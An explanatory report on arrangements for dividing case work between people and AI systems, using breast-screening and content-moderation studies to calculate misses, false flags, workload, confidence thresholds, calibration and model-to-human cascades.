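# Workflow designs for dividing labor between people and AI systems

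## Five ways to divide the work, and how to compare them

Organizations that use AI on a stream of cases need a fixed rule for who handles each case, in what order, and whose answer stands. This report calls such a rule an arrangement. Breast-screening programs use one to divide mammograms between radiologists and software. Social media companies use them for reported posts, law firms for the documents they must search before a trial, and customer-support departments for incoming questions. Five arrangements are common. The same AI, with the same accuracy, can do quite different amounts of good and harm under each, because the arrangement determines which cases a person looks at and therefore which mistakes anyone can notice.

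### One reported post, five arrangements

Suppose one man writes to another on a social network, "You're dead on Saturday," and a third user reports it as a threat. The writer may be joking about a match between their rival amateur football teams, or he may mean it. The platform can err by removing a joke or by leaving up a threat.

Suppose the AI works as a first-pass filter on every incoming report, and moderators see only the ones it keeps. If it keeps this one, a moderator reads the post and her answer stands. If it discards the report, the AI's answer stands and no employee opens the post. The main risk is that the AI discards a report it should have kept, because moderators cannot catch an error in a report they never see. The platform finds out when somebody complains, or when staff read a random sample of the discards to estimate the share that the filter should have kept, which document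 reviewers call elusion.

With an AI second reader, the moderator still reads the post and records an answer, and the AI gives an opinion on the same post. If they agree, the case closes. If they disagree, another person settles it, which is called arbitration. The model for this design is breast screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* explains that most screening programs outside the United States have two people read each mammogram. The second reader may or may not know the first one's decision, and a panel arbitrates when they differ. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* compares two ways of using an AI as the second reader. In one, the AI counts as the second reader whenever it agrees with the first human. In the other, it counts only when both think the woman needs no further tests, so a second human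 still reads every case that the first one finds suspicious. In either version, and on the platform too, nobody catches a mistake that both readers make. If the moderator and the AI both take the threat for banter, the case closes, and their agreement makes it look safer than it is.

Parallel independent judgments resemble this but need no arbiter. The moderator and the AI each judge the post without seeing the other's answer, and a rule fixed in advance combines the two. The rule might remove the post if both say it is a threat, if either does, or if the average of their scores is high enough. The combined answer stands, even where the moderator would have rejected it. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites the example of astronomers who found supernovae by merging volunteers' classifications of images with a neural network's. No rule corrects a case that both judges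 got wrong, but which other errors go unseen depends partly on the rule. If removal takes both votes, a threat that the moderator spots but the AI misses stays up, and nobody looks at it again. If one vote is enough, a joke that either mistakes for a threat comes down, also without further review.

Human review of flags can start before anyone has complained. The AI scans what users publish and flags posts that may break the rules, and a moderator sees each flagged post alongside the AI's suspicion and makes the final decision. Flagging brings moderators posts they might never have seen, whereas a filter removes cases that people would otherwise have read. Threats the AI misses stay up without review, much as they do with a filter. Wrong flags can also go unnoticed. If the AI flags a joke as a threat and a moderator confirms it on her four-hundredth flag of the day, the log shows a human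 decision. This is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) describes human approval as weak protection when reviewers cannot identify failure. Even a diligent moderator cannot tell a joke from a threat if she sees one line of text without the thread above it.

In the remaining arrangement, the AI writes and the person edits. The moderator receives a draft ruling on the post, with a message telling its author which rule he broke. She changes what she thinks is wrong and sends the result as her own. She has a fair chance of catching a false statement but is much less likely to notice an omission, such as an earlier exchange in which the two men arranged Saturday's match. Editing isn't limited to prose. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), a review of experiments, describes one in which people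 estimated a house price, saw the AI's estimate, and then adjusted the AI's number to produce the final figure.

Researchers usually divide the field into fewer categories. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* derives the vast majority of designs from three workflows: the AI advises a person, a rule combines their predictions, or each case goes to one or the other. Drafting is missing because all three workflows produce predictions, not text. Research is also concentrated on one design. The largest cluster in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* contains 18 studies, 34% of the total, in which one AI assists one person who alone may make the final decision. That design is close to the moderator with her flag. Studies of it reveal little about filters, where the important question is what happens to cases that no person sees.

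### Confidence decides the path, not the arrangement

Confidence-based routing is a rule for deciding which cases take which path, rather than a sixth arrangement. Many AI systems give each answer a confidence score, meant to express how likely the answer is to be right, and the organization picks the threshold for handing a case over. A platform might let the AI remove posts that it scores as near-certain threats and pass the doubtful ones to moderators, who can bring cultural context and common sense. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* describes that split as common in online moderation. A similar rule can be added to any of the five arrangements. For example, an AI second reader might close a case only when it agrees with high confidence, and a support department might send high-scoring drafts unedited.

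Organizations also route work by its stakes. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever the AI has consistently beaten the existing systems in tests, but leaves the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts to people.

A Scottish breast-screening study called GEMINI gives the clearest view of how far arrangement and threshold are separate choices. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) took one commercial AI with four preset thresholds and specified 17 workflows in advance for 10,889 women. On live cases, they used the AI as an additional check on women whom two human readers had already cleared. This led to 11 more cancer diagnoses and raised the reading workload by 6%. In simulation, a stricter threshold reduced that increase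 to 4% but missed one of the 11 cancers. The threshold affects how much work an additional check adds, but no threshold makes the check save labor. A different arrangement did save labor in simulation. When the AI agreed with the first human reader that a woman needed no tests, it served as the second reader. This workflow cut the workload by 37% and still caught every cancer that routine reading had found.

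### The measures

Meta has moved roughly half of its human review requests to large language models and plans to pass 90% for some types of content, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Employees complained to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave alone. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports those complaints along with Meta's reply that its AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and finds 10% more actual violations. Both sides could be right, because the average over all posts can improve while wrongful removals in one language get worse, and Meta's figure for "mistakes" combines harmless posts taken down with harmful posts left up.

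We need four shares to separate them, which the GEMINI counts illustrate. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are of the kind being looked for. Between them, the human readers and the AI found cancer in 117 of the 10,889 women, so prevalence was about 1.1%. Sensitivity is the share of those cases that a reader finds. Routine reading by two humans found 106 of the 117, or 91%. This somewhat overstates its sensitivity, because the 117 don't include any cancers that both the humans and the AI missed, and the three-year follow-up that would reveal them had not yet happened.

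Specificity is the share of cases without the target condition that the reader correctly leaves unflagged. The human readers asked 4.5% of the women, about 490 people, to return for tests. About 384 of them had no known cancer, which puts the readers' specificity at about 96%. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that do have the condition. Here it was 106 out of 490, or 22%.

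A specificity of 96% alongside a precision of 22% looks odd until prevalence comes in. The relation is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

When the cases being sought are rare, a small error rate on the many other cases produces more false alarms than there are cases to find. The same readers' precision would rise to 74% in a population where one woman in ten has cancer, and drop to about 2.5% where one in a thousand does. So a vendor who tests a moderation system on a sample in which half the items are violations will report a higher precision than the system can achieve on the live queue. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is an even worse guide, because a reader who cleared every woman in the Scottish study without looking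 would have been 98.9% accurate.

"Recall" has different meanings in legal document search and cancer screening. In document search, it means sensitivity, the share of relevant documents that the search found. In screening, the recall rate is the share of screened women whom the clinic asks back for more tests. A lawyer who read that the Scottish readers had a recall rate of 4.5% would conclude that they had missed nearly every cancer. The terms "sensitivity" and "call-back rate" avoid this confusion.

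Workload can be measured in cases read or in minutes spent, and the two measures can differ a good deal. Most published savings are counted in cases. In GEMINI, the AI's extra flags sent 1,345 mammograms back for human review, and 63% of those reviews took 30 seconds or less, against an average of 59 seconds for an ordinary reading. Counting cases therefore overstates the work of checking those flags. Elsewhere, counting cases can understate the work. Reviews that lasted two to five minutes ended in a call-back far more often than the quick ones (31% against under 1%), which suggests that the cases needing action are the slow ones. If so, a filter that removes the easy half of a queue will save less than half of the time. Savings also depend on the number of people per case. The study's main workflow would cut human readings by 31% if one person arbitrated each disputed case, but by only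 19% if three did.

### From the Fitts list to levels of automation

The question of what to hand over to machines is older than AI. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) compared the abilities of people and machines in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a research plan for American air traffic control. They thought people were better than the machines of the day at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. They thought machines were better at five: responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once.

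A designer who took the lists literally would give each task to whichever side does it better. The psychologists who wrote them cautioned that they could not foresee what engineers would build, and they deliberately left out cost. The human list has also aged, since it includes perceiving patterns, and platforms now use moderation AI to perceive patterns in what people post.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) treats automation as a matter of degree rather than a choice between person and machine. It divides a task into four stages (acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), each with its own level of automation. The levels range from the person doing everything to the computer acting alone. In between, the computer may suggest an action, act once a person approves, or act unless a person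 vetoes it in time. Software handling the reported post might gather the thread and rate it without help, but only suggest a removal.

Both schemes suit an operator with a task better than an organization with a queue. First, they don't account for volume. Meta told the Oversight Board, the body that reviews its content decisions, that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. At that volume, 99% accuracy leaves a million mistakes a day. Even the seemingly modest level of automation "act once a person approves" would occupy some 35,000 people working eight-hour shifts if each approval took ten seconds. Second, a queue has more than one level of automation. When a first-pass filter discards some posts and moderators read the rest, automation is complete for the discarded posts and slight for the others.

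Comparing how well a radiologist and an AI read mammograms also leaves out prevalence. A clinic could know which one reads better and still not know that 1,290 of the 1,345 extra flags in GEMINI would lead to no cancer diagnosis.

Such a mix of cases also affects the person who reviews them. The earlier writers anticipated this, though their lists and levels don't account for it. Fitts and colleagues warned that people who monitor automatic equipment grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and they proposed that machines should monitor people instead. Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. The change is still hard to quantify. All but one of the 17 GEMINI workflows relied on simulation, which, as de Vries and colleagues acknowledge, assumes that readers perform just as well when their workload changes.

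## Calculating what each arrangement does to one queue

A designer can run a crude version of the GEMINI simulations by hand. In an invented example, a queue of 10,000 cases contains 200 of the kind the organization is looking for. A person finds 85% of those 200 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800. The AI finds 90% and wrongly flags 10%. These figures are realistic. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* reports that when screening abstracts for medical research, language models match people's sensitivity, at 86.6%, but have lower specificity.

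To keep the calculations simple, we assume that errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to miss a case because the person missed it. We also assume that arbiters are as accurate as any other person.

### The sums

One person reads all 10,000 cases, finds 0.85 × 200 = 170, misses 30, and wrongly flags 0.05 × 9,800 = 490. The AI alone needs no human reads, misses 20, and wrongly flags 980.

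If the AI works as a first-pass filter, the person reads only the 1,160 cases it keeps, of which 180 are sought cases and 980 are wrong flags. She finds 85% of the 180, or 153. That leaves 47 sought cases missed, 20 because the AI discarded them and 27 because she dismissed them. She also wrongly accepts 5% of the 980 wrong flags, or 49.

In this arrangement, the person and the AI both judge every case, and a second person arbitrates when they disagree. Of the 200 sought cases, both find 153, both miss 3 (0.15 × 0.10 × 200), and they disagree on 44. Of the other 9,800, both wrongly flag 49, the AI alone flags 931, and the person alone flags 441, so they disagree on 1,372. The arbiter therefore reads 1,416 cases, which brings the total read by people to 11,416. She misses 15% of the 44 disputed sought cases, about 7, so the arrangement misses about 10 in all. She upholds 5% of the 1,372 disputed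 wrong flags, about 69, so with the 49 undisputed ones, about 118 wrong flags remain.

With two people and no AI, the readers disagree on 51 sought cases and 931 others. The two readers make 20,000 reads, and the arbiter makes 982 more to settle the disagreements. The readers jointly miss 4.5 sought cases and the arbiter misses another 7.7, for a total of about 12. The readers jointly raise 24.5 false flags and the arbiter adds 46.6, for a total of about 71.

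| Arrangement | Human reads | Sought cases missed (of 200) | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10,000 | 30 | 490 | 26% |
| AI alone | 0 | 20 | 980 | 16% |
| AI filter, then a person | 1,160 | 47 | 49 | 76% |
| Person plus AI, with arbitration | 11,416 | about 10 | 118 | 62% |
| Two people, with arbitration | 20,982 | about 12 | 71 | 73% |

The filter misses more sought cases than either the person or the AI would miss alone, because both have to flag a case. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) shows that, for medical tests in general, requiring two positive results lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, while accepting either one does the reverse. It also shows that running the tests in sequence is as accurate as running them in parallel and needs fewer tests. So parallel judgments under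 a "both must flag" rule would produce the same 47 misses and 49 false flags as the filter, but would take 10,000 reads instead of 1,160. Under an "either may flag" rule, they would produce 3 misses and 1,421 false flags.

If the AI scans every item and people review the ones it flags, the calculation is the same as for the filter. Editing drafts doesn't fit the table because a draft can be wrong in many more ways than a yes-or-no answer can.

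### When both miss the same cases

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because a faint tumor is hard for both the radiologist and the software to detect. Böttcher and colleagues also assume it, and say that medical writers commonly do so because it simplifies the mathematics.

Suppose that 15 of the AI's 20 misses are among the person's 30. Neither has become less accurate, but they now both miss the same 15 sought cases, instead of 3. The arbiter never sees those 15 because the person and the AI agree on them. They disagree on 20 other sought cases, and the arbiter misses 3 of those. The person-plus-AI arrangement now misses 18 cases, almost twice as many as before.

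If $b$ is the number of sought cases that both miss, then

$$\text{missed with arbitration} = b + 0.15\,(50 - 2b) = 7.5 + 0.7b$$

$$\text{missed with a filter} = 50 - b$$

Overlap between the person's errors and the AI's helps the filter and hurts the AI second reader. A filter loses a case when either judge misses it, so it loses fewer cases when both miss the same ones. With 15 shared misses, its total drops from 47 to 35. A second reader is there to catch the other reader's misses, so it catches fewer when their errors overlap. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among cases that tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those that tested negative. In the queue, the person finds 165 of the 180 sought cases that the AI finds (92%) but only 5 of the 20 that it misses (25%).

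Whether the AI's errors are independent of the person's matters as much here as a large difference in accuracy. An AI with independent errors could find as few as 74% of the sought cases, and the person and AI together would still miss about 18. A buyer who compares two products by sensitivity alone would prefer the one that finds 90%, but might gain nothing from its higher sensitivity.

Overlap can also be expressed as a correlation. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use this formula for the chance of a joint error, where $e_P$ and $e_A$ are the error rates of the person and the AI:

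$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_P e_A + \rho \sqrt{e_P(1-e_P)\,e_A(1-e_A)}$$

With miss rates of 0.15 and 0.10, the 3 shared misses in the first calculation correspond to a correlation $\rho$ of zero, and 15 shared misses correspond to a correlation of about 0.56. Guo and colleagues also prove, for their model, that above some level of correlation no rule for combining two answers and their confidence scores can beat the better judge alone. Their formula for that level holds only for judges who do little better than chance, so it does not give the level for this queue.

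A correlation of 0.56 is close to the 0.54 implied by counts that Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) published in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*. They ran a commercial AI on the mammograms of 454 women who had survived one breast cancer and developed another in the other breast. The AI and the radiologists both found 205 of the cancers. The AI alone found 66, the radiologists alone found 38, and neither found 145. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only about 85. The radiologists also missed 79% of the cancers the AI missed, compared with 75% in the invented queue. Ordinary screening may show less overlap, because most of these women had dense breasts and some of the tumors were not visible on the mammogram at all.

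AI and human readers miss partly different cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which the two had disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those people missed.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reported smaller gains from AI help on the task where the AI's errors correlated most with people's. A stronger AI does not necessarily solve this problem. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), Kong, Lyu and colleagues model evidence as a pool of cues and define overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI improves by drawing more cues at random from the same pool, the expected overlap does not change. They suggest training the AI to supply what people lack, which can make the pair more accurate even if the AI alone is no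 better.

### When the reviewer goes along with the AI

The filter produces 49 false flags only if the reviewer rejects 95% of the AI's wrong flags, as she would if she had come across those cases without the AI's prompting. If she accepts half of the wrong flags instead, false flags rise to 490, as many as one person would produce by reading the whole queue without AI.

Half is a plausible guess. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists read mammograms on which a first reader, human or AI, had already marked suspicious spots. They upheld 201 of the first reader's 394 false flags, or 51%. When the first reader had correctly seen no cancer, they raised a false flag in 55 of 998 readings, or 5.5%. The exact rates should not be applied to a screening program, because the set contained 95 cancers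 among 220 women and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

Uncritical acceptance is only one possible explanation for false flags that survive review. A first reader's false flags tend to fall on things that look like cancer, which would mislead many people even without prompting. The radiologists corrected 63% of the AI's false flags on benign coarse calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. In the invented queue, if all 490 of the person's own false flags were among the AI's 980, the filter would let through 490 even with a perfectly conscientious reviewer. An organization that finds 490 false flags in its log can't tell from the total whether it needs a different AI or a more attentive reviewer.

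The assumption about arbiters is shaky for the same reasons. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), 22 readers arbitrated past cases with Google's AI in the second reader's place. They overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false flags, so 26% stood rather than the 5% assumed here. If the arbiter in the invented queue upheld 26% of the 931 false flags raised only by the AI, the arrangement's total would rise from 118 to about 315.

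### What to measure first

An organization should replace the invented figures with its own before it chooses an arrangement. It needs to know:

- The volume of cases, which determines how many people it needs for each job. With an AI second reader, 14% of this queue goes to arbitration, and in some British screening services the radiographers who read mammograms may not arbitrate. Volume also limits what a pilot can reveal: a random 1,000 cases from this queue would contain about 20 sought ones, of which the AI would miss about two.
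- The prevalence of the sought cases. With 20 in the queue instead of 200, the filter's precision would drop from 76% to 23%.
- The cost of each kind of error, and whether anyone can reverse it. Counting all errors alike, the filter makes 96 and the person-plus-AI arrangement about 127. But the latter finds 37 more sought cases for 69 more false flags, so, labor aside, it does better once a miss costs more than about two false flags. A platform can restore a post it wrongly removed. A missed cancer may go untreated until it causes symptoms.
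- The minutes per case, timed separately for easy cases, disputed cases and the follow-up of flags.
- The accuracy of the person and the AI on the same cases. Separate tests don't reveal overlap, and neither do records from a working filter, where people see only what the AI passes on. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* warns that estimates from such sequences are generally biased unless the analyst corrects for the selection. With 15 shared misses, the reviewer behind the filter would seem to find 92% of sought cases, although she finds 85% of them in the full queue. The test should also count cases that the AI cannot process. Those made up 8.7% of the women in the study by Warren and colleagues, and they would still need two human readers.
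- The quality of the reference answers, meaning the answers that count as correct when someone scores the person and the AI.

Reference answers are usually trusted too much. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites error rates of 15% to over 40% when a single reviewer extracts data from studies. In its own data, a second look changed about a third of the audited labels for one criterion, mostly because reviewers had understood the definition differently. Labeling errors distort measured sensitivity more when the sought cases are rare. Suppose the person labeling the invented queue wrongly marks 1% of the 9,800 other cases as sought. That adds 98 false entries to the 200 real ones. The AI correctly leaves most of the false ones unflagged, but they count as misses, so its measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 64%.

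Measured sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's AI had a sensitivity of 91% when only cancers found at the screening itself were counted, and 54% when cancers found over the next 39 months were included.

A small, carefully labeled reference set helps. *amc* (2025), which describes software that classifies astronomy papers by telescope mission, recommends a sample on which reviewers reach consensus; the software's developers had earlier used about 100 examples. Such a sample also measures how often people make mistakes, a rate that organizations often assume is zero. In a queue like the invented one, a random sample of 100 would contain about two of the cases being sought, so the organization would have to add more on purpose.

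### Fewer reads, but how many fewer hours?

Two radiologists read every mammogram in Norway's national screening program. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculated how much time would be saved if an AI replaced one of the two radiologists for all of the roughly 247,000 women screened in 2024. At one minute per read, the reading took 6.5 person-years, and the AI would save about 3.3. Reading takes up only 9% of the work of radiologists at the 16 breast centers, so halving it would free 4.5% of their time. This may be an overestimate, because the measured average was 41 seconds per read, which the researchers rounded up to allow for work outside the recorded time.

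Reading is also less than half the work of screening itself. Radiologists spent another 2.9 person-years in meetings about suspicious or disputed cases, and 6.2 examining the women they called back, at about an hour each. If the AI raised the call-back rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, those examinations would take 10.8 person-years, and the increase would exceed the saving. On the same assumptions, the saving would disappear at a call-back rate of about 4.9%. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers rather than saving time.

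Arbitration offsets part of the time saved, even before anyone is called back. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* counts an arbitration as five ordinary reads, based on an earlier measurement of 132 seconds for an arbitration and 25 for an ordinary read. Replacing the second reader with AI cut ordinary reads by 46% but increased arbitrations by 60%, so total reading time fell by only 32%. Going from two people to a person plus AI has a similar effect on the invented queue, cutting the number of reads by 46% and, with each arbitration counted as five reads, reading time by 31%.

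The GEMINI timings suggested that a filter would remove mostly quick cases, and timings from Germany show the same pattern. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a screening program there in which the AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on those and 67 seconds on the rest, so skipping the tagged ones would save about 43% of reading time.

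The Norwegian timings are a minute per read, 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time per arbitration, and an hour for every flagged case. At these rates, the invented queue takes 797 hours for two people with arbitration and 770 for a person plus AI. Using the AI cuts reads by 46% but hours by only 3%. It saves 167 hours of first and second reading, but adds 90 hours of arbitration and 49 hours of following up extra flags.

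## Setting the confidence level at which the AI decides alone

The calculations so far assumed that every case of a given kind had the same chance of a wrong answer. In practice, an AI is much more reliable on some cases than on others. If its confidence scores reflect this, an organization can let it decide the high-confidence cases alone and give the rest to people. Costs determine the confidence threshold between the two groups.

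### The cost rule

Let $e_A$ be the chance that the AI is wrong about a case, $e_H$ the chance that a person would be wrong about the same case, $C$ the cost of an error and $r$ the cost of a review. Leaving the case to the AI costs $e_A C$ on average. Sending it to a person costs $r + e_H C$, because the organization pays for the review and still bears the person's mistakes. So a review is worth paying for when

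$$(e_A - e_H)\,C > r$$

Suppose an error costs 50, a review costs 2, and people get 5% of cases wrong. A reviewed case then costs 2 + 0.05 × 50 = 4.50, so letting the AI decide alone costs less as long as its risk of error is below 4.50/50, or 9%. Setting the threshold at 5%, where the AI becomes less accurate than a person, would ignore the cost of the review. On a case with a 7% risk, a review would prevent 0.02 errors on average, which saves 1, but would cost 2.

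The rule comes from C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 work on machines that read printed characters. Chow let the machine decline to answer at a fixed cost, an option now called the reject option. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates his result that the machine should decline whenever the expected cost of its best answer exceeds the cost of declining. In the example, the cost of declining is 4.50. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) splits this cost in the same way, into a weight on the expert's errors and a consultation fee.

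### When reviewers run out of time

Suppose a queue of 10,000 cases divides like this:

| AI's risk of error | Cases | Average risk | Expected AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | 7,000 | 2% | 140 |
| 9% to 14% | 1,000 | 11% | 110 |
| Above 14% | 2,000 | 30% | 600 |

The rule sends 3,000 cases to people, who get 150 of them wrong. The AI makes another 140 errors. At 50 per error, the 290 errors cost 14,500, and the reviews add 6,000, for a total of 20,500. Letting the AI decide everything would cost 42,500, and having people decide everything would cost 45,000.

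If the reviewers have time for only 2,000 cases, they should take the riskiest 2,000, which raises the threshold from 9% to 14% and the total cost to 21,500. Reviewing a random 2,000 of the 3,000 instead would cost about 27,800, because the AI would decide some of the riskiest cases. The new threshold can also be used to value extra staff time. A review at the 14% threshold prevents errors worth (0.14 − 0.05) × 50 = 4.50 and costs 2. Reviewing all 1,000 leftover cases would cost 2,000 and prevent 60 errors, worth 3,000.

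Many organizations can't put a price on a review but do know how many they can manage. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes this situation, where the limit is how fast people can process the cases passed to them. Franc and colleagues prove that a single threshold on risk is optimal whether the organization sets a price per review, a maximum error rate for the automated cases, or a minimum share to automate, though the value of the threshold differs. Their proof treats every handover as equally costly, so it leaves out differences in how well people do on different cases.

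An organization can see its options by plotting the error rate among automated cases against the share it automates. Researchers call this plot a risk-coverage curve, or an error-reject curve when it shows the share handed to people instead. In this queue, the error rate is 2% with 70% automated, 3.1% with 80%, and 8.5% with everything automated. If the confidence scores were unrelated to accuracy, the curve would be flat at 8.5%, and raising the threshold would not lower the error rate.

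### Two kinds of error, two thresholds

So far every error has cost 50. In the reported-post example, suppose that moderators miss 5% of real threats and wrongly remove 5% of harmless posts. If both errors cost 50, the AI should leave a post up when the chance that it is a threat is below 9%, remove it when the chance is above 91%, and otherwise send it to a moderator.

If leaving up a real threat costs 200, while removing a joke still costs 50, the two cut-offs move to about 2.3% and 79%. The lower one falls because leaving up a post with even a small chance of being a threat now has a high expected cost. The upper one falls too, because a moderator would leave up one real threat in twenty, at 200 each, and automatic removal avoids that risk. If the platform let the AI act alone whenever it was at least 91% sure of either answer, it would leave up posts with an 8% chance of being threats.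 Each would cost 16 on average, compared with about 5 if a moderator reviewed it.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) shows that a designer can add a pair of thresholds like this to an existing model without retraining it. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), when the model's probabilities are wrong, Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal, and a separate threshold for each class gives a better trade-off between errors and handovers.

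### Checking and repairing calibration

A threshold of 91% is in the right place only if the AI gets 91% of the cases with that score right. To check, the organization takes labeled cases that the AI did not train on, groups them by score, and compares the average score in each group with the share of right answers. An invented check on 1,000 cases might look like this:

| Confidence score | Cases | Average score | Share right | Gap |
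|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 100% | 500 | 98% | 93% | 5 points |
| 91% to 95% | 250 | 93% | 88% | 5 points |
| 70% to 91% | 150 | 80% | 77% | 3 points |
| Below 70% | 100 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of cases, is 4.4 points. This is the expected calibration error, the most common summary of calibration. The main problem is the 250 cases in the second row. The AI decides them alone but gets 12% of them wrong, so they should go to people.

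The usual repair is to fit a smooth curve that converts raw scores into observed frequencies, a method called Platt scaling when the curve is logistic. Here the curve would turn a raw score of 96% into about 91%, so the AI would decide alone only on cases with a raw score above 96%. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) fits a version of this curve to 100 labeled cases, after stretching out the raw scores bunched near the top. A sample that small requires little labeling but gives noisy estimates. If the true error rate were 9%, 100 cases would usually contain 3 to 15 errors.

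Labels are most useful near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, because the AI answers either way.

Besides being well calibrated, the score has to separate the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. An AI that gave every case in the 10,000-case queue a score of 91.5% would be perfectly calibrated, since it gets 8.5% wrong overall. But every case would then have a risk under 9%, so the rule would automate everything, at a cost of 42,500 instead of 20,500. A repair curve can't fix this, because it changes the scores but not their order.

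### Where a language model's score comes from

A language model that writes its answers has no single equivalent of the probability an image classifier produces for each possible label, so designers use several substitutes. They can use the probability the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer, or prompt it to state its confidence as a number. They can also ask it whether the answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no." Another method is to repeat the question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Designers can also train the model to add a special token after each answer marking it as confident or unconfident.

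Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025) compared most of these signals in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*. They used each signal to decide which questions a small model, Llama3-8B, should pass to a model almost nine times its size. The table shows the share of questions Llama3-8B had to pass on before the pair matched the larger model's accuracy, so a lower share is better.

| Signal | General knowledge (MMLU) | Science (OpenbookQA) | Math (GSM8K) | Medical exams (MedQA) |
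|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Probability of "yes" | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Answer's token probability | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| The same, after training on the task | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Trained confidence tokens | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |

To train the confidence tokens, Chuang and colleagues ran the model on questions with known answers, added the confident token to its right answers and the unconfident token to its wrong ones, and trained the model on these labeled answers. They excluded the text of the wrong answers from the training signal so that the model learned to label them as unconfident without learning to repeat them. The confidence score is the probability of the confident token divided by the combined probability of the two tokens.

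The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both methods involve training on the task. On general knowledge, the confidence tokens cut handovers from 90% to 39%, even though the token probabilities did better on two of three calibration measures. Another drawback of stated confidence is that the numbers cluster around a few values, which leaves little room to adjust a threshold.

Training on one kind of question carries over only partly. When Chuang and colleagues trained the tokens on the science questions and tested them on general knowledge, the share of questions handed over rose from 39% to 70%. They call the loss slight, but with the same increase, a support department that launched a new product would see its handovers nearly double. They did not test agreement across samples, though they cite earlier findings that the most consistent answer is often not the most correct one.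 A model that has learned something false can repeat it every time. The models date from 2024, so an organization should repeat the comparison on its own system before relying on these percentages.

### From small model to large model to person

A larger model can stand between the small one and the person. In the cascade that Fanconi and van der Schaar built, a small model answers first, a larger one takes over if confidence in that answer is low, and a person decides if the result is still too uncertain. They set the thresholds to minimize

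$$P(\text{error without handover}) + \lambda_c \times \text{computing cost} + \lambda_a \times P(\text{handover to a person})$$

They set $\lambda_a$ at 0.1, so a handover counts as a tenth of an error. The worked example above gives a similar value, 4.50/50 = 0.09.

Fanconi and van der Schaar's best design used the larger model to check the small one's answer before deciding whether to replace it. Checking takes little computation because the larger model only has to read the answer and reply yes or no, while producing a new answer means writing out its reasoning. They measured the accuracy gained per unit of extra computing cost, relative to using the larger model for everything. On easy school science questions, this measure rose by 118% when they used the probability of "yes" from a single check, by 39% when they asked the larger model for a numerical rating, and by 50% when they averaged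 five ratings. When the small model checked its own answers, no method brought a clear gain.

The gain was 38% on harder science questions and indistinguishable from zero on two sets of medical exam questions. That is discouraging for hospitals, which have good reason to want an AI that recognizes its own mistakes. But the small model had only about 1 billion parameters and the large one 8 billion, and today's models are far stronger.

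### Learning where people err

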